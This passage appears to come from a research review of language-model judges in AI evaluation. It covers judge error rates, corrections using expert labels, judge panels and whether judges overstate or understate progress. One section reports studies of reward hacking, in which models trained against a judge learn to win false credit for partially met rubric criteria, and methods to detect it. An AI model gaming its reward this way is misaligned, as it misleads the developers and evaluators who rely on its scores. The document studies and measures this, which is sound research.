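- *How the judge decides.* Real judges do not rely entirely on their own answers. They also respond to other evidence, such as a careful derivation or a model that fails to stop.
- *Which mistakes the judge shares.* If the judge's mistakes differ from the weaker model's, both answers look wrong to it and it has no reason to prefer the worse one.
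- *Who knows what.* Stronger models do miss some questions that the judge gets right, and on those the judge can correctly mark them down.

Language-model judges can still rank real systems incorrectly. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared two groups of search systems, those that use language models to order results and those that do not. The judges favoured the first group so strongly that they reversed the order of the two groups. They also had trouble ranking the best systems, which differed only slightly.

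In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges graded the answers. A Qwen model tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the panel's overall ranking. On MindEval, a benchmark with more specialised rubrics, four of the five judges ranked the models identically.

A weak judge is most trustworthy when the evaluated models differ widely in ability and the questions have definite answers. Remeli and Hardt tested only questions with definite answers, and did not test models that developers had trained to win comparisons. It is much harder for a weak judge to rank two leading models from rival companies on open-ended requests.

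### What a rank says about the size of progress

Even a perfect ranking leaves the distances between models open. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extended the Bradley–Terry formula to judges of unequal quality. With $s_i$ for the strength of model *i* and $\gamma_k$ for the sensitivity of judge *k*, the probability that the judge prefers model *i* to model *j* is

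$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

The verdicts depend only on the product of the judge's sensitivity and the difference in strength between the models. If every gap between models were twice as large and every judge half as sensitive, the verdicts would look the same. Xu and colleagues therefore have to fix the scale by convention. They also have to assume that sensitivity is positive, because reversing the ranking and making every sensitivity negative would fit the verdicts equally well.

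Estimating each judge's sensitivity improves the ranking. Xu and colleagues simulated judges of unequal quality, then analyzed their verdicts as if all the judges were equally good. As verdicts accumulated, the margins of error shrank around incorrect estimates of the models' strengths.

Strengths give some indication of how far apart models are in accuracy. In Remeli and Hardt's tests, the linear correlation between strength and accuracy averaged 0.88 with gpt-oss-20b as the judge and 0.93 with o3, so a model far ahead in strength was usually far ahead in accuracy too. But strength doesn't show whether a model did well in absolute terms, because a model can come first on a test that every model fails.

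Suppose a new model beats its predecessor in 52.5 per cent of comparisons. By the win-rate formula, a judge that always recognises the right answer would produce this figure if the true score had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, doubling the number of problems solved, or from 90 to 95 per cent, halving the number of errors. A judge with *r* = 0.75 would produce it if the score had risen by 10 points. The new model ranks higher in all three cases, and telling them apart requires some answers graded by people or against an answer key.

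## How far can human labels and better designs correct the scores?

If experts grade some of a model's answers, researchers can compare those grades, called *labels*, with the judge's and correct the model's measured score. Labels are the expensive part, so it matters how much a judge reduces the number needed.

### Solving for the true score

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the simplest correction by solving the formula for the measured score for *b*:

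$$b = \frac{\text{measured score} + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

This is Rogan and Gladen's correction from disease screening. Suppose experts label 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge accepts 92 of the good answers and rejects 80 of the bad ones. Then *p* is 0.92 and *q* is 0.80. If the judge accepts 84.8 per cent of answers on the whole benchmark, the corrected score is (0.848 − 0.20) / 0.72, or 90 per cent.

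The corrected score has a wider margin of error than the raw one because *p* and *q* are estimates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for this. For their example judge (*p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.7) and a measured score of 30 per cent, narrowing the 95 per cent interval to less than 10 points takes about 200 labels, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers. They also corrected GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on Chatbot Arena comparisons. This reduced the bias for all six models they tested, but the average interval was still 18 to 27 points wide across models.

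Researchers could instead ignore the judge and average the experts' grades. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with *p* and *q* both at 0.9 improves on that average only if the model's true score is between about 17 and 83 per cent. For a model with a true score of 95 per cent, both rates would have to reach about 0.96. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

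### Error rates from an older model's answers

Measuring *p* and *q* once and reusing them for every new model would require far fewer human labels. Lee and colleagues' correction allows this if the judge's error rates stay the same.

Suppose they don't. A new model also has a true score of 90, but it uses less familiar methods, and the judge accepts only 85 per cent of its good answers instead of 92. Its measured score is 78.5. Correcting this with the old *p* and *q* gives (0.785 − 0.20) / 0.72, or about 81 per cent, which is 9 points too low. In general, the error in the corrected score is

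$$\frac{b\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) - (1-b)(q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}})}{p_{\text{old}} + q_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

For a strong model, a change in *p* causes most of the error in the corrected score. If *q* had fallen from 0.80 to 0.60 instead, the corrected score would have been less than 3 points too high, because the model gives few bad answers. The denominator magnifies either error when the judge is weak.

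In Fiedler's biology test, both judges' raw scores wrongly put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates, *p* and *q*, widened the gap to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other, roughly two to three times the raw gaps. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left the estimates too uncertain to rank the models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95 per cent interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points.

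The shared correction can mislead even when a check first finds that the judge's error rates look similar for the two models. In mathematics, *p* + *q* − 1 did not differ significantly between the models, which were almost tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating *p* and *q*. It works in three steps:

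1. The judge grades a large number of the evaluated model's answers, and the researchers take the average.
2. Experts and the judge both grade a small random sample of the same model's other answers.
3. The researchers calculate the average gap between the judge's grades and the experts' on that sample, and subtract it from the first average.

Write *J* for the judge's grade and *E* for the expert's, with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. With *N* answers graded only by the judge and *n* graded by both, the estimate is

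$$\hat b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (J_k - E_k)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 84.8 per cent of 10,000 answers. On another 500 answers, which experts also assess, the judge accepts 85.0 per cent and the experts accept 90.4 per cent. The judge's rate on those 500 is 5.4 points below the experts', so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 84.8 + 5.4 = 90.2 per cent.

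The second term estimates the judge's bias for this model, so the result is right on average however poor the judge is. But it may be no more precise than the experts' grades alone. For the judge with *p* = 0.92 and *q* = 0.80 and a model with a true score of 90, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the experts' grades has a variance of 0.089, while the grades themselves have a variance of 0.090. The 10,000 extra verdicts would then add almost no precision.

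A refined version therefore takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain average of the experts' labels, choosing the weights that minimise the variance. Here each would get about half the weight, giving 90.3 per cent. With the best weights, the combined estimate is never less precise than the experts' labels alone.

This refined version did best in Fiedler's tests. In mathematics, it placed Gemma less than a point behind with both judges, and its intervals included the true gap, which was close to zero. In biology, it ranked the right model first but overestimated the lead, giving 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other when the true lead was 4.8.

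The drawback is that every new model needs fresh labels. Lee and colleagues also point out that the labeled sample must have the same share of good answers as the benchmark. If researchers choose unusually difficult answers to study the judge's mistakes, the average gap will be wrong for the benchmark, but a correction based on *p* and *q* can still work.

### Why 1,000 labels become 500, not 50

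How many labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can make a random sample of labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many. The proof covers good-or-bad verdicts and methods that do not model the individual questions. The table applies this limit to the judge with *p* = 0.92 and *q* = 0.80.

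| True score | Agreement (%) | ρ² | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.0 | 0.53 | 474 |
| 70 | 88.4 | 0.52 | 478 |
| 90 | 90.8 | 0.36 | 638 |
| 95 | 91.4 | 0.24 | 760 |
| 99 | 91.9 | 0.06 | 936 |

As the evaluated model improves, the judge agrees with the experts more often but reduces the need for expert labels by less. When the true score is 95, about two thirds of the answers the judge rejects are good, so a rejection is weak evidence of a mistake.

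Dorner and colleagues prove in their main theorem that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. The judge can then at best halve the number of labels, so a project that needed 1,000 expert labels would still need at least 500.

In the theorem, agreement measures the judge's ability and the true score measures the model's. On yes-or-no questions, a judge's agreement equals its own accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no better than the model. On other tasks, the comparison makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering.

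The savings in their experiments were usually smaller than the limit of a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they graded models against each judge's own answers and calculated the largest possible saving from how well those grades correlated with grades from the real answer key. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's verdicts on six models with experts' verdicts. The saving came close to a factor of two in some cases but never reached it.

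Using a judge's uncertainty saves slightly more human labels. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, the savings increased for every model. The savings factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 per cent less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

There are several ways around the limit:

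- *Tasks where checking is much easier than solving.* With the error rates that Luong and colleagues found when Gemini 2.5 Pro checked short olympiad answers against a key, and a true score of 90, about 137 labels could do the work of 1,000.
- *Specialised judges.* With enough training data, a judge could become much better at grading a task than the evaluated model is at doing it. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. Replacing 1,000 labels with 50 would take a judge that makes at most a tenth as many mistakes.
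- *Better sampling.* Researchers can divide the answers into groups and label some from each. But in Dorner and colleagues' tests on leading models, adding a judge to this kind of sampling still rarely saved more than half the labels.

### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so a method that accepts a little bias could do better. Shen and colleagues estimate the true score and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best explain both the expert labels and the judge's other verdicts. With few labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so they restrict each rate to a range.

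The ranges come from the same labels. If the judge accepted 36 of 40 answers that experts called good, a standard calculation gives a 75 per cent chance that *p* is between about 0.82 and 0.94. The search has to stay within that range, which gets narrower with more labels.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting a separate range for each group increased the reduction to up to about 30 per cent. If error falls in proportion to the number of labels, matching those reductions with existing methods would take roughly 10 and 43 per cent more labels. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce. If the true rate lies outside the range, more data will not remove the resulting bias. The method also needs labels on the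 evaluated model's own answers, so it does not solve the problem of reusing old labels.

### How many opinions are in a panel?

Using several judges costs much less than hiring experts. A majority vote removes mistakes that the judges make independently, but not those they share. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

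independent judges. However many judges join, this number cannot exceed $1/\bar\rho$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding similar judges could not raise that above 2.6.

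The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On a second set of the same kind, the panel was right on 77.7 per cent and the best judge on 84.2 per cent. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those.

Weighting the votes and using a more varied panel helped little. Across four datasets, the best stable weighting method closed only 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Keeping one judge from each family slightly reduced the effective number of judges, to 1.9, and asking the judges to reason step by step had the same effect. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" are minority opinions. But the effective number was also about 2 on RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a fixed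 preferred answer.

Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3 per cent of pairs.

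Adding weaker judges made the errors more varied but had mixed effects on accuracy. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on only 91.5 per cent of the same pairs. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel scored 71.3 per cent and the three leading models scored 68.0. The effective number of judges measures how much their errors overlap, so it does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

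Shared errors also make differences between systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs that ten small judges had graded. In one category, 28 per cent of the samples showed a statistically significant difference only if the researchers counted all 1,000 votes as independent.

### Which verdicts should a person check?

A panel's behaviour can still help experts decide where to look. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score for each verdict without using any labels. It combines three warning signs:

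- The judges, taken together, do not clearly favour either answer.
- An individual judge is unsure, or its confidence does not match what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- The verdict is sensitive to changes in the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric.

Each sign becomes a percentile, *z*, compared with other items in the benchmark. The risk score is

$$1 - \sqrt[3]{(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)}$$

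For one item, percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 gave a risk of 0.79. For another, all the judges agreed, but the risk was 0.97 because the verdict was among the most sensitive to changes in the conditions.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27 per cent of the time on average. In the half of verdicts that the method rated safest, 14.7 per cent were wrong, compared with 17.4 per cent for the best simpler measure. That is a useful improvement, but Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict, especially when the judges share a bias.

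Experts who check only the risky verdicts can't apply the average gap they find to the whole benchmark, because those verdicts are not typical. They also need to label some of the safe ones and weight each group by its share of the benchmark.

All these corrections treat the experts' labels as the truth, but some labels are poor standards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a simple program using only surface features of the answers could reproduce 67.4 per cent of MT-Bench's human votes. Correcting a judge to match those votes could preserve a preference for style.

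### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Some benchmarks can avoid relying on a judge's opinion, for example by running code against tests. Running the tests takes little effort, even when the program is advanced. Writing tests that cover enough cases takes much more, and even good tests can't measure whether the code is clear or easy to maintain.

A proof checker such as Lean gives a stronger guarantee, but only for mathematics and software properties that someone has written in a formal language. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

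In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly regard formal verification as powerful where it applies but unable to cover tasks whose requirements are informal or incomplete.

### Models as critics, people as referees

Marro and colleagues propose a benchmark for problems whose answers people can no longer grade as a whole. They assume that an expert who could not certify a 50-page proof may still be able to check a single step that someone has flagged as wrong. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if no other model can show a specific error in it.

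They tested this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2:

1. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, giving 352 questions.
2. The other models looked for faults in the question and the author's answer. A single confirmed fault removed the question.
3. Every other model answered the question, which gave up to 2,464 answers. The question's author either accepted each answer or pointed to a particular error or unexplained gap.
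4. The two models could debate the objection, and models not involved in the dispute then voted on it. If they were not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate ruled on that one claim.

A variant of the Bradley–Terry formula then estimates how strong each model is at answering and how difficult its questions are for others.

The human work took about 90 hours, or 15 minutes per question, and running the models cost about $3,300, including preliminary studies. The rankings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics competitions, though the eight models differed so much in ability that they were easy to rank.

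The rankings hardly changed when a language model replaced the human referees (correlations of at least 0.98), even when that model was GPT-3.5, the weakest in the study. Ruling on a narrow objection seems much easier than solving the problem. Finding errors was also easier than avoiding them. If GPT-5.4's verdicts are taken as correct, the models were right in 88 to 96 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 16 to 99 per cent of their answers.

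The method can prove an answer wrong but not right. When Marro and colleagues compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2 per cent contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 per cent for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 per cent between leading models. But leading models could agree on a wrong answer, and the method will miss the mistake if every critic shares it. Kohli's and Hossain's results make that a real possibility.

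The method also works only where someone can point to a specific error, which excludes much creative writing and policy advice. Its results depend on which critics are used. Marro and colleagues suggest rerunning the same questions as stronger critics appear, but new critics change the standard just as a new judge does, so they would have to check the earlier models' answers too.

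## Do judges make AI progress look smaller or larger than it is?

Judges can make progress look smaller or larger than it is, depending mostly on how often the evaluated models succeed. When most answers are right, a judge does the most damage by rejecting good ones, which hides progress. Accepting bad answers can do far more damage when most are wrong, because it may make a small advance look large. A reliable reference answer greatly reduces this second risk, but developers increase it when they train their models to score well with a judge.

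### The case that judges hide progress

A judge with constant error rates always shrinks the measured gap between two models. Faulty reference answers further lower the highest score a model can get, and on Omni-MATH-2 an old judge also marked some of strong models' correct answers wrong. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models by more than the improvement being measured. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) cites work of this kind and warns that an apparent plateau on a benchmark can reflect the judge's errors rather than a limit on the models.

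Judges seem to be stricter than people in some settings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Kundu and Barbosa, who found that language models gave essays lower marks than people did, and Mathew and colleagues, who found that models penalised minor errors that people discounted. When Artificial Analysis upgraded the judges on three benchmarks in August 2026, scores on its overall index rose slightly, and it attributed the rise to more robust grading.

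A demanding scoring rule can magnify the effect of a judge's strictness. On GDP.pdf, an attempt has to pass every criterion, and tasks have nearly 13 criteria on average. If the judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect answer to a task with 13 criteria passes only 77 per cent of the time (0.98¹³ ≈ 0.77). If the judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent, a perfect answer passes only 51 per cent of the time. Leniency matters less under this rule, because an answer that fails three criteria can pass only if the judge overlooks all three failures.

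### The case that judges exaggerate it

The best evidence comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which compares judges' verdicts with test results on the same work. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent tries to fix a reported bug in a real software project, and the project's tests show whether the fix works. Li took 35 published sets of fixes for the same 250 bugs, all produced by one simple agent program run with different models and settings. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged each fix from the bug report and the changed code, without running any code or seeing the tests.

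The better an agent was, the more often the judges accepted its failed fixes. On the same faults, they accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Even GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three judges, accepted between 2 and 69 per cent of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent.

Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, before collecting any of these verdicts. On average, the judges overstated the change from the older version to the newer one by 2.8 points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.2), which is large given that half of the true changes were smaller than 5 points. According to the tests, Opus 4.5 fixed 4 points more of the faults than Opus 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges put the gain at 10 to 16 points.

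The 2.8 points combine two opposing effects. The judges' general inaccuracy shrank the typical gain by about 4 points, but the change in their error rates between versions added 6.8.

Eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, showed the same rise in false acceptance on the same 250 faults. Tests can be wrong, and a judge will look lenient if it accepts a working fix that a bad test has failed. To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the fixes alongside the official solution. Of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23 per cent, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Bad tests therefore don't seem to explain the rise, although GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no person has yet reviewed the fixes.

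Judges in QEDBench accepted flawed proofs, which suggests that the problem is not confined to code. It could also get worse as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence from Goel and colleagues that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a new judge would miss more of the errors made by the new model it evaluates.

### Two series with four generations each

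The two invented series below show how much the starting point matters. In the first, models start out good and the judge marks a growing share of their correct answers as wrong.

| Generation | True score | *p* | *q* | Good answers rejected, per 100 | Bad answers accepted, per 100 | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 76.4 |
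| 3 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 84.1 |

The models' true error rate fell by 25 points, from 30 per cent to 5, but the judge's figures show a fall of only about 15 points, from 30.5 per cent to 15.9. Progress also seems to be running out, because the judge's figures show a last gain of 2 points when the true gain was 5.

In the second series, the tasks are very hard and the models' wrong answers become more convincing.

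| Generation | True score | *p* | *q* | Good answers rejected, per 100 | Bad answers accepted, per 100 | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 21.3 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 50.0 |

Here a true gain of 15 points is measured as about 41. The last model appears to solve half the tasks but solves only a fifth, and nearly two thirds of the answers the judge accepts are wrong.

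A formula that Li uses, rewritten here with *p* and *q*, accounts for both results:

$$\text{measured gain} = (p_{\text{old}}+q_{\text{old}}-1)(b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}) + b_{\text{new}}(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}) + (1-b_{\text{new}})(q_{\text{old}}-q_{\text{new}})$$

The first term is the gain that a judge with unchanged error rates would report. The other two are the effects of changes in *p* and *q*. A judge can wrongly reject only right answers, so the change in *p* is multiplied by the share of right answers, *b*. It can wrongly accept only wrong answers, so the change in *q* is multiplied by 1 − *b*. The three terms come to 21.3, −6.7 and 0 points near the top, and 12.8, 0 and 28.0 points on the hard tasks.

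The same formula shows how far *q* must fall before a judge exaggerates progress, if *p* stays constant. On the hard tasks, a fall from 95 per cent to about 92 cancels the shrinkage, and a larger fall inflates the gain. Near the top, *q* would have to fall from 90 per cent to 15 to cancel it, because only 5 answers in 100 are wrong by the end.

### Which error rate changes in practice?

In the hard series *q* falls steeply, but with real judges it has varied even more between agents. There is less evidence for the fall in *p* near the top. In Li's coding data, the judges accepted working fixes more often when they came from stronger agents, so *p* rose with ability.

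On AgentRewardBench, the set of expert-labelled web sessions, 12 of 15 graders tended to recognise successes less often when the agent was stronger, though with only four agents this could easily be chance. All 15 mistook the strongest agent's failures for successes more often than they did other agents' failures on the same tasks. In 90 comparisons between two agents, the graders missed 27 differences that the experts' labels established and claimed only 2 that the labels did not support.

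A model's habits can also lower *p*. Li examined customer-service conversations from τ-bench, which checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. By that check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9 points on retail tasks. Three judges exaggerated the lead to between 11 and 21 points, but another judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 18. Company policy forbade calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o broke it much less, but the database check didn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations. Its verdicts may fairly measure how well the models followed the policy, but if used to measure completed tasks, they would make an improvement look like a decline.

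Task difficulty may also affect how lenient judges are, but the effect differs between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the judges were most lenient with failed fixes for bugs that few other agents had fixed, which is also where leniency distorts scores most. On AgentRewardBench, they were more lenient on tasks that other agents had solved.

On hard benchmarks, a reliable answer key prevents most of the score inflation caused by judges accepting wrong answers. With a key, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 99.6 per cent of wrong olympiad answers. At that rate, a model with a true score of 5 per cent would gain less than half a percentage point from judging errors. Humanity's Last Exam is very hard, but its judge has a key, so errors in the key probably understate progress more than the judge's leniency overstates it.

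### Training a model to please a judge

So far, the judge's errors have changed only because the models' answers changed. Developers can also push a model, deliberately or not, towards answers that the judge scores wrongly. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely, so if a language model supplies the scores, training favours whatever that judge scores highly.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

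$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is random error. A constant *B* would not affect the gain between two models. The gain becomes inflated when training increases *B*, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To detect it, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and checks whether the gap between their scores widens as training goes on.

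In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gain can be false. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers.

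With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, rising from 39 to 65 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A typical false credit went to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

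GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind of false credit was nearly the same for both judges. A model that has learned to exploit one judge may therefore also score too high with a judge it wasn't trained with, so using a judge that developers don't train with can't fully protect a benchmark.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't fully solve the problem either. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These results may not apply to leading models, because the experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and developers of leading models may use better judges or stop training sooner.

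#### Arena data and Arena-Hard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested whether training on data from a public leaderboard raises a judge-graded score. The researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, identical except for the share of training data from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers to Arena-Hard prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of arena data in training (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MMLU score (%) |
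|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 Elo points by the Bradley–Terry formula. But the score on MMLU, which is scored without a judge, fell slightly.

LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard uses no human labels, so the result does not support any claim about human votes. It is right that the experiment did not measure votes. The researchers relied on a 98.6 per cent correlation between the Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena rankings, but a correlation across existing models does not show that training which raises one score will raise the other as much.

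The objection doesn't affect the finding about judge-graded scores, but it is still unclear how much of the rise was undeserved. Arena conversations may have taught the model to answer such requests better, and MMLU would not detect that. Having people compare the three versions' answers blind would show how much they share GPT-4o's preference.

### Which way each mechanism pushes

| Mechanism | Measured progress looks | When it applies | Evidence |
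|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rates | Smaller | Any imperfect judge that is better than chance | Certain as arithmetic, but real error rates vary |
| More good answers rejected | Smaller | High true scores, unfamiliar methods or habits | Mixed: weak signs for web agents, the opposite for code |
| More bad answers accepted | Larger | Low true scores, no answer key or tests | Strong for code, suggestive for proofs |
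| Faulty reference answers | Smaller | High true scores | Strong, from expert audits |
| Every criterion must pass | Smaller | Long rubrics | Arithmetic, if errors are independent |
| Baseline too weak | Smaller | Win rates near 100 per cent | Strong |
| New kind of model | Smaller | Old judge compares answers to easy questions | One study with five reasoning models |
| Tuning to a judge | Larger | Training rewards resemble the benchmark's judge | Strong for small models, unknown for leading ones |
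| Preference for long answers | Larger, if answers get longer | Chat benchmarks with old judges | Strong for early judges, weak for recent ones |
| Family preference | Either | The premium changes between releases | Good on the premium, thin on trends |
| Change of judge | Either | Operator joins old and new scores | Strong |

Evidence about judges' biases can become outdated quickly. Research from 2023 reported effects of 20 to 40 per cent from judges' preference for long answers, but Norman and colleagues' measure of this bias was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested.

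### How much do headline benchmarks depend on judges?

The table sorts some prominent benchmarks of late 2026 by what the judge has to decide. The last column gives each group's weight in Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index. FrontierMath, HealthBench and GDPval-AA are not part of the index.

| What decides the score | Benchmarks | Weight in the index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks answers, runs tests or inspects the result | FrontierMath, CritPt, Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench-AA | 40 |
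| A judge compares a short answer with a stored one | HLE-Diamond (a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam), AA-Omniscience | 25 |
| Tests, plus a judge with a rubric | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15 |
| A judge with a rubric | GDP.pdf, HealthBench | 5 |
| Judges compare two pieces of work, in some cases with a rubric as well | AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA | 15 |

Formal proofs in Lean belong with the benchmarks in the top row.

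Judges therefore make open-ended decisions on three benchmarks, which together carry 35 per cent of the index's weight, and one of those is graded partly by tests. If judges overstated a gain on all three by 2.8 points, the average error in Li's coding study, the index would overstate it by about 1 point. An error of 11.6 points, the largest for any version pair in that study, would add about 4 points. For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the version of the index then in use. Most of a gain that size would remain after correcting for an average error, but errors as large as the worst one could account for most of it if they were all in the same direction.

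The calculation is rough because AA-Briefcase enters the index as an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so an error of 100 Elo points changes the index by only 0.75 points. Even a false gain of 200 Elo points, as large as the whole rise on Arena-Hard, would add only 1.5 points to the index.

The August change of judges gives a rough idea of judge error on benchmarks with stored answers. The largest increase for any model was 2.7 points on the index, and the same models stayed at the top. The check is limited because the old and new judges may share some errors, and Artificial Analysis updated another benchmark at the same time.

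### Progress where no judge is involved

Benchmarks without judges also show large gains, which suggests that lenient judges aren't responsible for most of the apparent progress. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where a program checks the final answers, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that the 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for the model OpenAI released in September 2026.

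Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 faulty Tier 4 problems between those two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But even if GPT-5 Pro had answered all 19 correctly and received no credit, crediting those answers would have raised its score to only 52 per cent, leaving at least 46 points of the gain.

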